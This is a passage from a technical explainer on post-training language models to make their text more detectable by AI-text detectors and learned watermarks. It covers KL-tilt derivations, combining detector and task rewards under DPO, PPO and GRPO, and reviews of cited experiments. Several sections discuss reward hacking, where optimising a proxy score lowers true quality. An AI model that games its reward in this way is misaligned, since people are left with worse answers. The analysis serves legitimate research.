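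## Why can a detector score and a task score pull a model in opposite directions?

A green-list watermark favours words without regard to their meaning. A trained detector instead gives high scores to particular habits of style, which may be more common in a model's good answers or in its bad ones. If they are more common in the bad ones, training the model to raise its detector score makes its answers worse.

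### How a KL penalty reshapes the model

Take a single prompt. Let D(y) be the detector score of a response y and T(y) its task score, and suppose that training uses only the detector. The program looks for the policy π that maximises

average of D − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base model and λ is the strength of the push. A larger λ makes it cheaper to move away from the base model. (In the earlier notation, λ is 1/β.)

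The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) × exp(λD(y)) / Z

where Z is the base model's average of exp(λD), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. The definition of π_λ implies that λD = log(π_λ/π₀) + log Z. Substituting this for D turns the objective into

(1/λ) × log Z − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π_λ)

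The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π_λ, so the maximum is at π_λ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the prior and exp(reward) as the evidence. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), tilts also give the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

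The formula shows why quality is at risk. Two responses with the same detector score keep their relative probabilities, even if one is excellent and the other is wrong. Whenever a bad response has a higher detector score than a good one, it becomes more likely relative to the good one.

Real training only approximates the tilt. Drawing even one token from the exact tilt would require a sum over every possible continuation (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Soft best-of-n is an approximation that needs less computation. It draws n responses from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λD). Reinforcement learning approximates the tilt from a limited number of samples.

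### From the tilt to a covariance

Now increase λ by a small amount ε. This multiplies each response's weight by exp(εD), which is roughly 1 + εD. Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, each one in effect changes by a factor of 1 + ε(D − D̄), where D̄ is the current average detector score. Responses that are more detectable than average become more likely, and the others become less likely. The average task score therefore changes by

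ε × average of (D − D̄) × T = ε × Cov(D, T)

The covariance is usually written as the average of (D − D̄) × (T − T̄), but this is the same number because D − D̄ averages zero. Dividing by ε gives the central result:

rate of change of the average task score = Cov(D, T)

The covariance is over responses from the model at that value of λ. Khalaf and colleagues derive this formula for soft best-of-n and use it to find the strength of push at which a true score peaks. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same step to bound how much a policy loses when its reward model is inaccurate.

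Training for detectability lowers quality if detectable responses tend to be worse, because the covariance is then negative, and raises quality if they tend to be better. Training against the detector makes λ negative and reverses both effects. When the model is trained for detectability, the detector score changes at the rate Cov(D, D), which is its variance, so it keeps rising as long as the model's responses differ in detectability.

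The covariance is also symmetric, so a push on the task score alone changes the average detector score at the same rate, Cov(T, D), as a push on the detector score alone changes the average task score. Experiments that train for quality and then measure detectability can therefore help establish the covariance's sign.

Whether the two scores conflict in training depends on how they vary among responses to the same prompt, because training can't change which questions users ask. Suppose a model answers easy questions well in a bland, detectable style, and hard questions badly in an unusual, less detectable style. Across all its answers, detectability and quality rise together. But among the answers to each question, the blander ones may be worse, and then training for detectability lowers quality.

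### Five responses

Suppose the base model gives one of five responses to a prompt, A to E, with equal probability. The task score could be ROUGE-L, and the numbers are invented.

| Response | Detector score | Task score | Detector score minus 0.6 | Task score minus 25 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 21 | +0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 26 | +0.2 | +1 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 24 | +0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
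| D | 0.4 | 29 | −0.2 | +4 | −0.8 |
| E | 0.2 | 25 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 0.6 and 25. The products of the deviations from these averages add up to −1.9, and dividing by five gives a covariance of −0.38. Most of this comes from response A, which is the easiest to detect and has the lowest task score, and response D, which has the highest task score and is fairly hard to detect. A small push towards detectability alone therefore lowers the average task score by about 0.38 points for each unit of λ.

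Yet response B is above average on both scores. A model that always gave B would have a detector score of 0.8 and a task score of 26, so both averages would rise despite the negative covariance. The detector score is a poor guide to B, though, because training on that score alone always raises A by more than B. A training program also needs the task score if it is to prefer B, for instance when it chooses which responses to reward.

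### How far the rule reaches

The covariance describes the next small step, and it changes as the model moves. For the five responses, the tilt formula gives the exact averages at any strength:

| λ | Average detector score | Average task score | KL from base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0.23 | 25.47 | 1.19 |
| −5 | 0.31 | 25.86 | 0.64 |
| −1 | 0.53 | 25.35 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 25.00 | 0 |
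| 1 | 0.66 | 24.61 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 23.35 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 22.52 | 0.75 |

At λ = 1, the average task score is 0.39 lower, almost exactly as the covariance predicts. At λ = 10, which corresponds to the β of 0.1 that Xu, Yao and Liu used, the model gives response A about two thirds of the time.

Training against the detector at first raises the average task score, which peaks at about 25.87 near λ = −4.5 and then falls back towards 25. By that point the model outputs mostly D and E. D is both better and more detectable than E, so the covariance has become positive and pushing further against the detector lowers quality. Measuring the covariance only once, before training, would not have revealed this change.

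Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways a true score can change as a method optimises a stand-in for it. The true score can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (their definition of reward hacking), or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that any bounded true score changes direction at most once, but this claim is too broad. If the typical task score rises, falls and rises again as the detector score increases, its average under the tilt can do the same. The claim holds when the typical task score has a single peak or trough.

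A push also uses some of the allowed KL divergence, leaving less for other goals. For a small push, the divergence is roughly λ² × Var(D) / 2, so doubling λ roughly doubles the gain in detector score but quadruples the divergence. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, prove a more general version of this result for the distance between tilts by two different rewards.

With the five responses, a KL budget of about 0.03 can raise the average detector score from 0.60 to 0.66, with a task score of 24.61. Using the same budget to raise the task score brings it to 25.67 but lowers the detector score to 0.56. Pushing both scores up in proportion to their natural spread gives a detector score of 0.63 and a task score of 25.33. Both improve, but each gains at most half of what it would if the whole budget were used on it alone. The conflict would be milder if the two scores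 were less negatively correlated, and it would disappear if they rose and fell together perfectly.

The third limit is that selecting responses for a high score tends to favor those whose score overstates their quality, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the reward model's score equal to the true score except in a top slice of responses, where a higher score meant a lower true score. As the number of candidates grew, always taking the highest-scoring one eventually lowered the average true score. Even when the two scores disagreed on just the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned soft best-of-n did about 10% better than always taking the highest-scoring response, once there were around 50 candidates.

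They then used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, which served as the ground truth. Some runs showed the same rise and fall. In others, the small model's score conflicted with the larger model's from the start, and the best policy was the unchanged base model.

This problem affects the two scores differently. For a provider that will use the same detector after release, a high detector score is the goal itself. A task score such as ROUGE-L or a judge's mark is nearly always a substitute for what users want. The detector score becomes a substitute too if the provider hopes that other detectors or human readers will recognise the text.

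### What preference training does to detectability

Preference training raises the score that a language model's responses get from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people (or a judge model) would prefer. This score is a task score, so training on it with a KL penalty shows whether detectability rises or falls as the task score increases.

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model after pretraining, after supervised tuning on example answers, and after PPO with a KL penalty that kept it close to the supervised model. In one task, the models followed everyday instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 compared their responses with a stronger model's. In the other, they answered questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where many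 answers contain code.

| Task and measure | Pretrained | After supervised tuning | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions: win rate, % | 1.14 | 9.44 | 20.62 |
| Instructions: AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions: AUROC, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Questions: ROUGE-L | 14.9 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Questions: AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Questions: AUROC, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

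PPO raised both quality and detectability on instructions, which suggests a positive covariance. Both fell on questions, which also fits a positive covariance but is weaker evidence, because PPO was raising a third quantity, a reward learned from readers' votes, that evidently didn't track ROUGE-L. Xu and Zubiaga conclude that preference training tends to make text more detectable, although PPO made text less detectable in their own question-answering results.

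Each test used only 100 machine texts and 100 human texts, so an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03. The drop from 0.89 to 0.84 could therefore be chance, while the rise from 0.80 to 0.91 probably isn't. For the instruction task, the human texts were expert answers to biomedical questions, so the detectors may have been responding partly to the subject. But the human texts were the same at all three stages, so the subject can't easily explain the rise.

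Length probably explains part of the conflict. When asked about soil for cactuses, the pretrained model replied with one short sentence, the supervised model added acidity and compost, and the PPO model also gave unrequested advice about watering and sunlight. Both detectors did better on longer outputs, and judge models tend to score longer answers higher. The tilt depends on the scores regardless of what causes them, so a covariance that comes from length still affects it. But if the judge's bias toward length inflates the win rate, part of the apparent link between quality and detectability may just reflect longer answers.

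*ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) found that reward models score text from preference-trained models above human text. Used as a detector, the score of a reward model that had not been trained for detection separated GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 92.8, better than DetectGPT (80.9) but below Fast-DetectGPT (96.1). The gap in scores was smaller on biomedical text written by experts. Averaged over stories, news and biomedical text, the AUROC was 79.0, and the reward model caught only 16.7% of GPT-4's texts at a 1% false positive rate.

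Lee and colleagues explain this as overshooting, where training for human approval moves a model's writing past the point where people write. If so, training a model to score higher on the reward model also makes its text easier to detect. However, they compare people with models, whereas the tilt depends on differences among one model's own responses. The responses that a reward model scores highest may or may not be the ones that a different detector rates as most machine-written.

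Saito and colleagues tested the sign of the covariance more directly, using the 2019 OpenAI detector and Llama-3. Training on the detector score alone lowered task scores by up to 1.5 points of ROUGE-L and 0.3 of a judge's mark. Training on the task score alone brought no reliable gain in detection. These results suggest a negative or near-zero covariance between the two scores, unlike the instruction results of Xu and Zubiaga. The sign evidently depends on the model, the detector and the definition of quality.

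### Post-training or capability?

Text might be detectable because of how capable the model is or because of post-training, the supervised and preference training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by comparing pretrained models with their own post-trained versions. Both versions continued the same openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news articles. Anand and colleagues kept only continuations within 20% of the human text's length, which removes the main confound in Xu and Zubiaga's work, and used a judge model to screen out garbled text from the pretrained models.

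Pangram, a commercial classifier, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained texts and 9.2% of the pretrained ones. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. In all five kinds of writing, the post-trained texts also shared shorter runs of words with a large collection of public text from before 2023 than the pretrained texts did. Since each pair of models had the same pretraining, a difference in capability is unlikely to explain these results.

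Text from pretrained models can still be detected. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) tested DivEye, a detector that measures how surprise varies through a text, on output from several training stages of the open model OLMo-3-7B. After training on text from all the stages, DivEye was 97.33% accurate on the pretrained model and 100% accurate on the versions trained with DPO or for step-by-step reasoning. Post-training again made detection easier, but by less than three percentage points. These results likely differ from Pangram's because commercial classifiers learn mostly from the output of assistants, and so miss machine text that lacks an assistant's style.

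Post-training does not always make text easier for likelihood-based tests to detect. In the experiments of Anand and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag post-trained text more often, though it also wrongly flagged more human text than the stronger detectors. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) used one post-trained model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, to continue human texts with and without task instructions. Detectors that need no training examples did much worse when the model had instructions. The weights were the same in both conditions, so text from the same post-trained model can be easy or hard to detect, depending on the prompt. This may be because these detectors score the text without the instructions, and wording that was predictable given the instructions looks improbable without them.

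Capability seems to have the opposite effect on detectability from post-training, since the larger Qwen3 models were harder to detect in tests by Saito and colleagues. Post-training may also differ between sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate capability, but a provider can't count on models automatically becoming easier to detect as they improve.

Post-training as a whole is also a poor measure of the covariance between the two scores, because it includes supervised tuning, in which a model imitates the style of example answers whether or not that style makes its own answers better. Lee and colleagues' finished detector, which they had trained further on human and machine text, recognised text from a model that had received only supervised tuning, with AUROCs from 94 to 99. An assistant's style can therefore arise without any reward for it. Before training, a provider can measure the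 covariance for its own model, detector and task by sampling several responses to each prompt and giving each response a detector score and a task score.

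## How is a single reward built from a detector and a task score?

A training program needs one number per response to decide which responses to make more likely. The usual way to get that number from several scores is a weighted sum. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of training methods, gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a model whose developers added a weighted reward for length to the rewards for correct and preferred answers. According to the review, such methods share the difficulty of keeping one component from dominating the others.

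### Why raw scores don't add up

The five responses from the last section have detector scores between 0.2 and 0.9 and ROUGE-L scores between 21 and 29. If the program adds the two scores, response D comes first with 29.4 and response A comes last with 21.9, the same first and last places as with ROUGE-L alone. The detector has almost no influence because its scores differ by tenths, while the ROUGE-L scores differ by whole points.

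Now suppose that the program records ROUGE-L as a fraction, so that 21 becomes 0.21. The responses are the same, but A now comes first with 1.11 and E comes last with 0.45, exactly as if the program had used the detector alone. Equal weights therefore mean very little until the two scores have a similar spread among the responses to a prompt. (Their averages don't matter. Adding 100 to every task score would leave the ranking as it was.)

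Xu and colleagues trained a model on a safety reward and a detector score together, using

α × (safety reward) + (1 − α) × (detector score)

with α at 0.5. Both numbers came from networks with the architecture of a reward model, so their spreads may have been similar, but nothing in the formula ensures this.

### Normalised scores and preference pairs

PUPPET, the training method of Saito and colleagues, puts the two scores on a common scale first. For each prompt the base model writes k responses, five in the main experiments. Each one then gets a detector score and a task score (ROUGE-L or a judge's mark). The combined score is

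S = α × z(detector score) + (1 − α) × z(task score)

where z subtracts the average over the k responses and divides by their standard deviation. In this formula α is the detector's share. In the formula of Xu and colleagues it is the task's share, so an α of 0.8 means opposite things in the two papers.

DPO learns from pairs, so the program keeps the response with the highest S as "chosen" and the one with the lowest S as "rejected", and discards the other three. For the five responses, S comes to:

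| Response | α = 1 (detector only) | α = 0.5 | α = 0 (task only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.15 | −0.19 | −1.53 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| D | −0.77 | 0.38 | 1.53 |
| E | −1.53 | −0.77 | 0.00 |
| Chosen | A | B | D |
| Rejected | E | E | A |

Selecting by detection score alone would favor response A, but selecting by task score alone would reject it. With equal weights, the program chooses B, which would not be chosen using either score alone. B is easier to detect than E (0.8 against 0.2) and slightly better at the task (26 against 25).

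For this prompt, B remains the chosen response for any α between about 0.43 and 0.83. The chosen response switches at different values of α for other prompts, so changing α shifts the training data more gradually over thousands of prompts.

The covariance rule from the last section extends to weighted sums. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small push on a combined score raises any one objective if that objective has a positive covariance with the combined score. For normalised scores with correlation ρ, the two rates of change, in standard deviations, are

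task score: (1 − α) + α × ρ

detector score: α + (1 − α) × ρ

The two scores have a correlation of −0.56 across the five responses, so both averages rise if α is between 0.36 and 0.64. At α = 0.5 they rise at the same rate unless the correlation is −1, which is a good argument for an even split as a default.

This argument is only about the first small step of training, though, and training takes many steps. Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarise news with a weighted sum of rewards that included coverage and faithfulness. The covariance between coverage and the combined score was negative for only about 2% of prompts. Even so, coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Faithfulness rose, presumably because a four-token summary has little room for a false statement.

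Normalising within a prompt can also magnify small differences between detector scores. Five scores between 0.991 and 0.995 can produce the same z-scores as five between 0.1 and 0.9. Once the detector is nearly certain about every response to a prompt, half of S may depend on differences too small to matter for detection in practice.

The method works poorly with only two responses, because their z-scores are always +1 and −1, however large or small the gap between them. If one response is more detectable and the other is better, S at α = 0.5 is zero for both, so the choice between them is arbitrary. This may partly explain why Saito and colleagues got weaker results on essays with k = 2 (a judge's mark of 7.02 and an AUROC of 94.0) than with k = 5 (7.19 and 99.3). A larger pool also contains better candidates, but raising k to 8 or 11 brought essentially no further gain.

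Ties are also a problem with judges, because a judge that gives whole marks from 0 to 9 will often give several of the five essays the same mark. Saito and colleagues instead average the ten possible marks, weighting each by the probability the judge model assigns to it. A judge that puts 60% on a mark of 7 and 40% on a mark of 6 gives the essay 6.6.

### How DPO, PPO and GRPO use the score

DPO, which Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023, starts from the exponential tilt of the last section, with any reward r in place of the detector score and 1/β in place of λ. If π* is the tilted policy, solving for the reward gives

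r(y) = β × log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β × log Z

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO also assumes that a response y⁺ wins against y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Putting the two together gives a loss that contains only probabilities from the two models:

loss = −log σ( β × log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β × log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

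Before training, π equals π₀, so the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

DPO counts as reinforcement learning in the sense that it aims at the same KL-penalised objective, but the model generates no new responses during training. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, much as in ordinary supervised learning, and S affects the result only by determining which responses are in the pairs. A pair counts the same whether B scores slightly or much higher than E. The pairs also come from the base model, so they stay the same even if training changes the covariance between the two scores.

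PUPPET matches the KL-penalised objective less closely than the derivation suggests. DPO assumes the weaker response can sometimes win, whereas PUPPET always labels the response with the higher S as chosen. The loss on such a pair keeps falling however far the gap in probability widens, so β alone doesn't fix a stopping point. Saito and colleagues train on the pairs only once, which limits the drift in practice.

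In PPO, the current model writes a response, the program computes its reward, and a second network, the value model, predicts the reward from the text so far. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion since the model wrote the response, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. Xu and colleagues use PPO with the detector's score as the reward.

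GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For the five responses at α = 0.5, the advantages are +1.22 for B, +0.82 for D, 0 for C, −0.41 for A and −1.63 for E. GRPO therefore also makes D more likely and A a little less likely, while DPO gets no training signal from either.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation only after the rewards are added, so the division does not solve the problem of units. If ROUGE-L dominates the total, it also dominates the normalised total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that normalising the total also loses information. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 if one response fails both tests and the other passes one. They are the same if the other passes both, although that response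 should be reinforced more strongly.

GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, as PUPPET does, and then normalises the sum over the whole batch. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to call software tools correctly and in the right format, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% and 76.3%. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation produced no correctly formatted output.

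*CorrGRPO* (2026) emphasises that the standard deviation of a total reward also depends on how the individual rewards vary together. When a detector score and a task score conflict, they partly cancel, so the total varies little between responses. Dividing by its small standard deviation then magnifies the remaining differences.

### What the methods cost

PPO needs the most memory because it has to run the model in training, a frozen copy of the base model, the value model, the detector and the evaluator. Xu and colleagues note, however, that a detector adds only one more reward model for a provider that already does preference training. GRPO doesn't need a value model but has to sample several responses to every prompt.

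DPO separates sampling and scoring from training. For 5,000 essay prompts, Saito and colleagues spent about 40 minutes sampling responses and 9 hours scoring them, with the judge taking most of the scoring time. For news summaries, sampling took 3.5 hours and scoring took 20 minutes. Training then took one to two hours on a single A6000, a workstation graphics card. To try another α, they only have to recombine the stored scores and train again.

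Under PPO or GRPO, the evaluator has to score new responses throughout training. The essay judge marked 25,000 essays in 9 hours. At that speed, a GRPO run with 200 rounds of 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt would need about 37 hours for marking alone. Training time is moderate when the reward takes less computation. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) used GRPO with a watermark's detection statistic as the reward, and training on four H200 data-centre processors took about 8 hours for a 4-billion-parameter model and 13.5 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures don't isolate the effect of the algorithm, since Saito and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

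Saito and colleagues chose DPO because they considered it more stable than PPO, but they didn't run PPO for comparison. There is some evidence of instability in GRPO. When Liu and colleagues used it to train a small model on maths problems, rewarding correctness and brevity, the model's correctness began to decline after about 400 steps. Fresh samples let the program respond when the relation between the two scores changes. They also give the model more opportunity to find text that a judge overrates, whereas DPO on stored responses can only rank text that the base model already writes.

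### A floor instead of a weight

A provider may find it hard to say what α should be. It is easier to ask for text that is as detectable as possible, provided that quality stays at least as high as before. This is a constraint:

maximise the average detector score, subject to average task score ≥ c

A standard way to solve it, the Lagrangian method, maximises

detector score + μ × (task score − c)

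and adjusts μ during training. When the average task score is below the floor c, the program raises μ, and when it is above, the program lowers μ. At any moment this is still a weighted sum, but the algorithm sets the weight, and the provider states its wishes in units of quality.

A quality floor can apply to the average or to every response, and the choice affects which answers users get. For the five responses, leaving the KL penalty aside, let the floor be the base model's average of 25. If only the average must meet the floor, the most detectable mixture gives B 80% of the time and A, the worst answer, 20% of the time, for a detector score of 0.82. B's extra quality makes up for A in the average. Requiring every response to meet the floor rules out A and C, so the model always gives B. This lowers the detector score only slightly, to 0.80, and no user gets the worst answer.

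Liu and colleagues tested a reward with a condition of this second kind. In their maths experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model earned a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens, which was much easier to learn than being correct. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers to competition problems exceeded the limit. Counting the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect, raising GDPO's accuracy on those problems from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. A provider could likewise count the detector score only for responses whose task score is above a minimum.

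The Lagrangian method has a more mixed record. Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives, mostly on small models, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity in maths. On one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, final accuracy was 0.44 with the Lagrangian method and about 0.36 with a fixed weighted sum, but the responses were three to four times as long as with Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached 0.42. On a newer Qwen3 model of similar size, most methods improved all three objectives, and among those that learned, only the plain weighted sum lost accuracy. Neither team used a detector score, so it is unclear whether a floor would beat a fixed weight for detectability. I expect the answer depends on which of the two scores is easier to learn.

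### Trade-offs that a fixed weight can miss

With a weighted sum, some compromises don't get the highest reward at any weight. Suppose a prompt has just three responses: A (detector score 0.9, task score 21), D (0.4 and 29) and a compromise F (0.6 and 25.5). F is on the Pareto frontier because neither A nor D beats it on both scores. But any weight α high enough for F to beat D is also high enough for A to beat F.

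On a plot with the detector score on one axis and the task score on the other, a fixed weight corresponds to a straight line with a fixed slope, which slides in from the top right until it touches a response. F lies slightly behind the line that joins A and D, so the sliding line always reaches A or D before F. A frontier with such a dent is called non-convex. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this geometry to argue against fixed weights in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reports that 100 runs with a weighted sum found only extreme solutions to an artificial problem with a non-convex frontier.

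The argument is weaker for language models because they sample their responses at random. A model that gives A 40% of the time and D 60% of the time has an average detector score of 0.6 and an average task score of 25.8, which is better than always giving F, so mixtures can fill in the dent. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes much the same point.

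But that result concerns averages, and each user reads only one answer. A model that alternates between A and D gives some users a poor answer and others an answer that the detector may miss, while F would be acceptable on both measures every time. The result also doesn't cover PUPPET's selection of pairs, which always takes the response with the highest S, so F can never be the chosen response for this prompt. *ParetoHqD* (2025) raises this objection to weighted sums in training on stored data. Finally, a real network's mixture for one prompt can't be set independently of the others, because all prompts share the same network weights. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that even a two-layer linear network can have optimal trade-offs between tasks that no weighted sum finds.

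How often this matters in practice is uncertain. Lu and colleagues scaled up the reward whenever training reached a new point on the frontier. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy in maths rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and its answers became shorter. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. This version of their method multiplies the whole reward and does not change the balance between objectives, so the gain is poor evidence that fixed weights had missed a dent in the frontier.

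### Limiting change is not the same as asking for quality

A KL penalty can't replace a task reward, because the penalty limits how far the model moves from the base model, while the rewards determine the direction. With the five responses, a model that always gives A and a model that always gives B each have a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.61, from the base model. They receive the same penalty, although their task scores are 21 and 26.

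In their text-completion experiments, Xu and colleagues used the detector's score as the only reward and relied on the KL terms to preserve the model's usefulness. This can work when the base model has many equally good ways to say something, since the model can then become more detectable with little loss of quality. If the more detectable responses are worse, the KL terms limit the loss of quality but don't reward the model for choosing a better response over a more detectable one.

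The penalty for moving away from the base model is still needed alongside a task reward, because ROUGE-L and judges' marks are most trustworthy on text like the base model's own. But the penalty also discourages useful changes, since any change that makes text more detectable moves the model away from its starting point. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the pull towards the base model with a pull towards human text or a stronger model.

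## What happens when the watermark itself is learned by reinforcement learning?

In the last section, the detector stayed fixed while the model learned to score well on it. A provider can also train the detector alongside the model, so that the two learn a shared signal. Xu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and presented it at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

Once both can change, the average detector score on the model's text can rise in two ways. The model can write different text, or the detector can give the same text a higher score. For a small training step the two effects add up:

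change in average score ≈ (effect of new text under the old detector) + (effect of the new detector on the old text)

Ordinary preference training keeps the reward model fixed, so it uses only the effect of new text. The learned watermarks below differ in which effect they use and in how they keep the signal from damaging the text.

### Training the model and the detector in turn

The detector of Xu and colleagues is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, just as a reward model does. Training starts with the detector alone. The base model answers a batch of prompts, and the detector learns to score these answers above human-written responses to the same prompts. The loss for each pair is, in essence,

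−log σ( D(machine text) − D(human text) )

where σ is the same function as in DPO, so the loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens.

After this warm-up, each step first freezes the detector and trains the model with PPO, using the detector's score as the reward. It then freezes the model, has it write new text, and trains the detector to tell that text from human text. Xu and colleagues ran 10,000 steps for OPT-1.3B and 5,000 for Llama-2-7B, with one prompt per step for Llama-2-7B because of limited memory.

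In RADAR, the detector and the paraphrasing model have opposite goals. Here both networks do better when machine and human text are far apart. This makes a strong signal easy to reach, but neither network is trained to prefer a signal that keeps the text good. Suppose the model began to end every answer with an odd phrase that the base model would write once in a million answers. The detector would soon learn to detect it, and AUROC would be close to 1. The phrase would add log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, to the KL penalty, which lowers the reward by about 1.4 when β is 0.1. The detector's score has no upper limit, so a reliable phrase could easily raise the reward by more than that.

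The published samples contain nothing this crude, although one watermarked passage from OPT-1.3B calls two articles "important pieces of journalism in which journalism should be read and discussed". The version without the watermark isn't much better. It credits one of the writers with a book that the prompt never mentions.

### How much does training the model add?

Xu and colleagues tested two tasks with 1,000 prompts each. In one, the models continued news articles for 128 tokens, and the detector's score was the only reward. In the other, the models answered questions from a safety dataset, and the reward was the equally weighted sum of a safety reward and the detector's score from the last section. A separate model rated how safe the answers were (higher is safer). In a "detector only" version, the researchers trained the detector but did no watermark training on the model, which helps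 show what the reinforcement learning contributed.

| Model and method | News: AUROC | News: FPR at 99% TPR | News: log-perplexity | Safety: AUROC | Safety: FPR at 99% TPR | Safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B, green list | 0.9698 | 57.7% | 2.53 | 0.7930 | 81.8% | 10.38 |
| OPT-1.3B, detector only | 0.9820 | 34.6% | 2.45 | 0.9904 | 8.3% | 10.46 |
| OPT-1.3B, both trained | 0.9985 | 0.9% | 2.42 | 0.9997 | 0.4% | 10.73 |
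| Llama-2-7B, green list | 0.9509 | 76.1% | 8.74 | 0.8613 | 82.5% | 2.01 |
| Llama-2-7B, detector only | 0.9963 | 1.3% | 8.68 | 0.9864 | 17.0% | 2.95 |
| Llama-2-7B, both trained | 0.9989 | 0.1% | 8.30 | 0.9947 | 3.8% | 2.70 |

Training both the model and the detector beats the green list on detection and quality throughout this table. But a large part of the advantage comes from the detector. On Llama's news text, a detector trained for that one model and given the prompt reached 0.9963 without any watermark. Training the model too raised this to 0.9989. The gain from training the model was much larger for OPT-1.3B, where the share of human texts flagged at 99% TPR fell from 34.6% to 0.9%.

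The prompt is a real advantage. A provider that checks its own logs has it, but a teacher with an essay usually doesn't.

OPT's safety score rose from 10.46 to 10.73 when the model was trained too, while Llama's fell from 2.95 to 2.70 as its AUROC rose from 0.9864 to 0.9947. A negative covariance between the two rewards would produce such a drop. But the drop is small, and Xu and colleagues report only one weighting and no error margins, so it may be noise. They suspect that 5,000 samples were too few for the larger model.

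The Llama figures in the perplexity column are labeled as log-perplexities but are probably plain perplexities. A log-perplexity of 8.30 would mean a perplexity of about 4,000, which is close to gibberish, and Zhao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.55 for unmarked text from the same model on the same news collection. If so, the trained model's perplexity is about 5% lower than the green list's. Perplexity also fell slightly compared with the detector-only version for both models, although training didn't reward that. This may only mean that the trained text became more predictable.

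One of the sampling watermarks did slightly better than the learned one on OPT's news text at the strict threshold, flagging no human texts at 99% TPR. The sampling watermark's log-perplexity was much worse, though its sampling settings may be the cause.

Zhao and colleagues tried to reproduce the method but left it out of their comparison because it never reached useful detection with ordinary random sampling on any of their datasets. They ran all their detectors without the prompt, and Xu and colleagues had sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens. Either difference could explain the failure, but until someone tests them separately, the near-perfect AUROCs above are best read as results for one set-up.

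### Rewarding a fixed statistical test

A trained detector comes with no guarantee about false positives on new kinds of human text. MarkTune, by Zhao and colleagues, avoids this by training only the model and keeping the detector fixed, so only the effect of new text remains.

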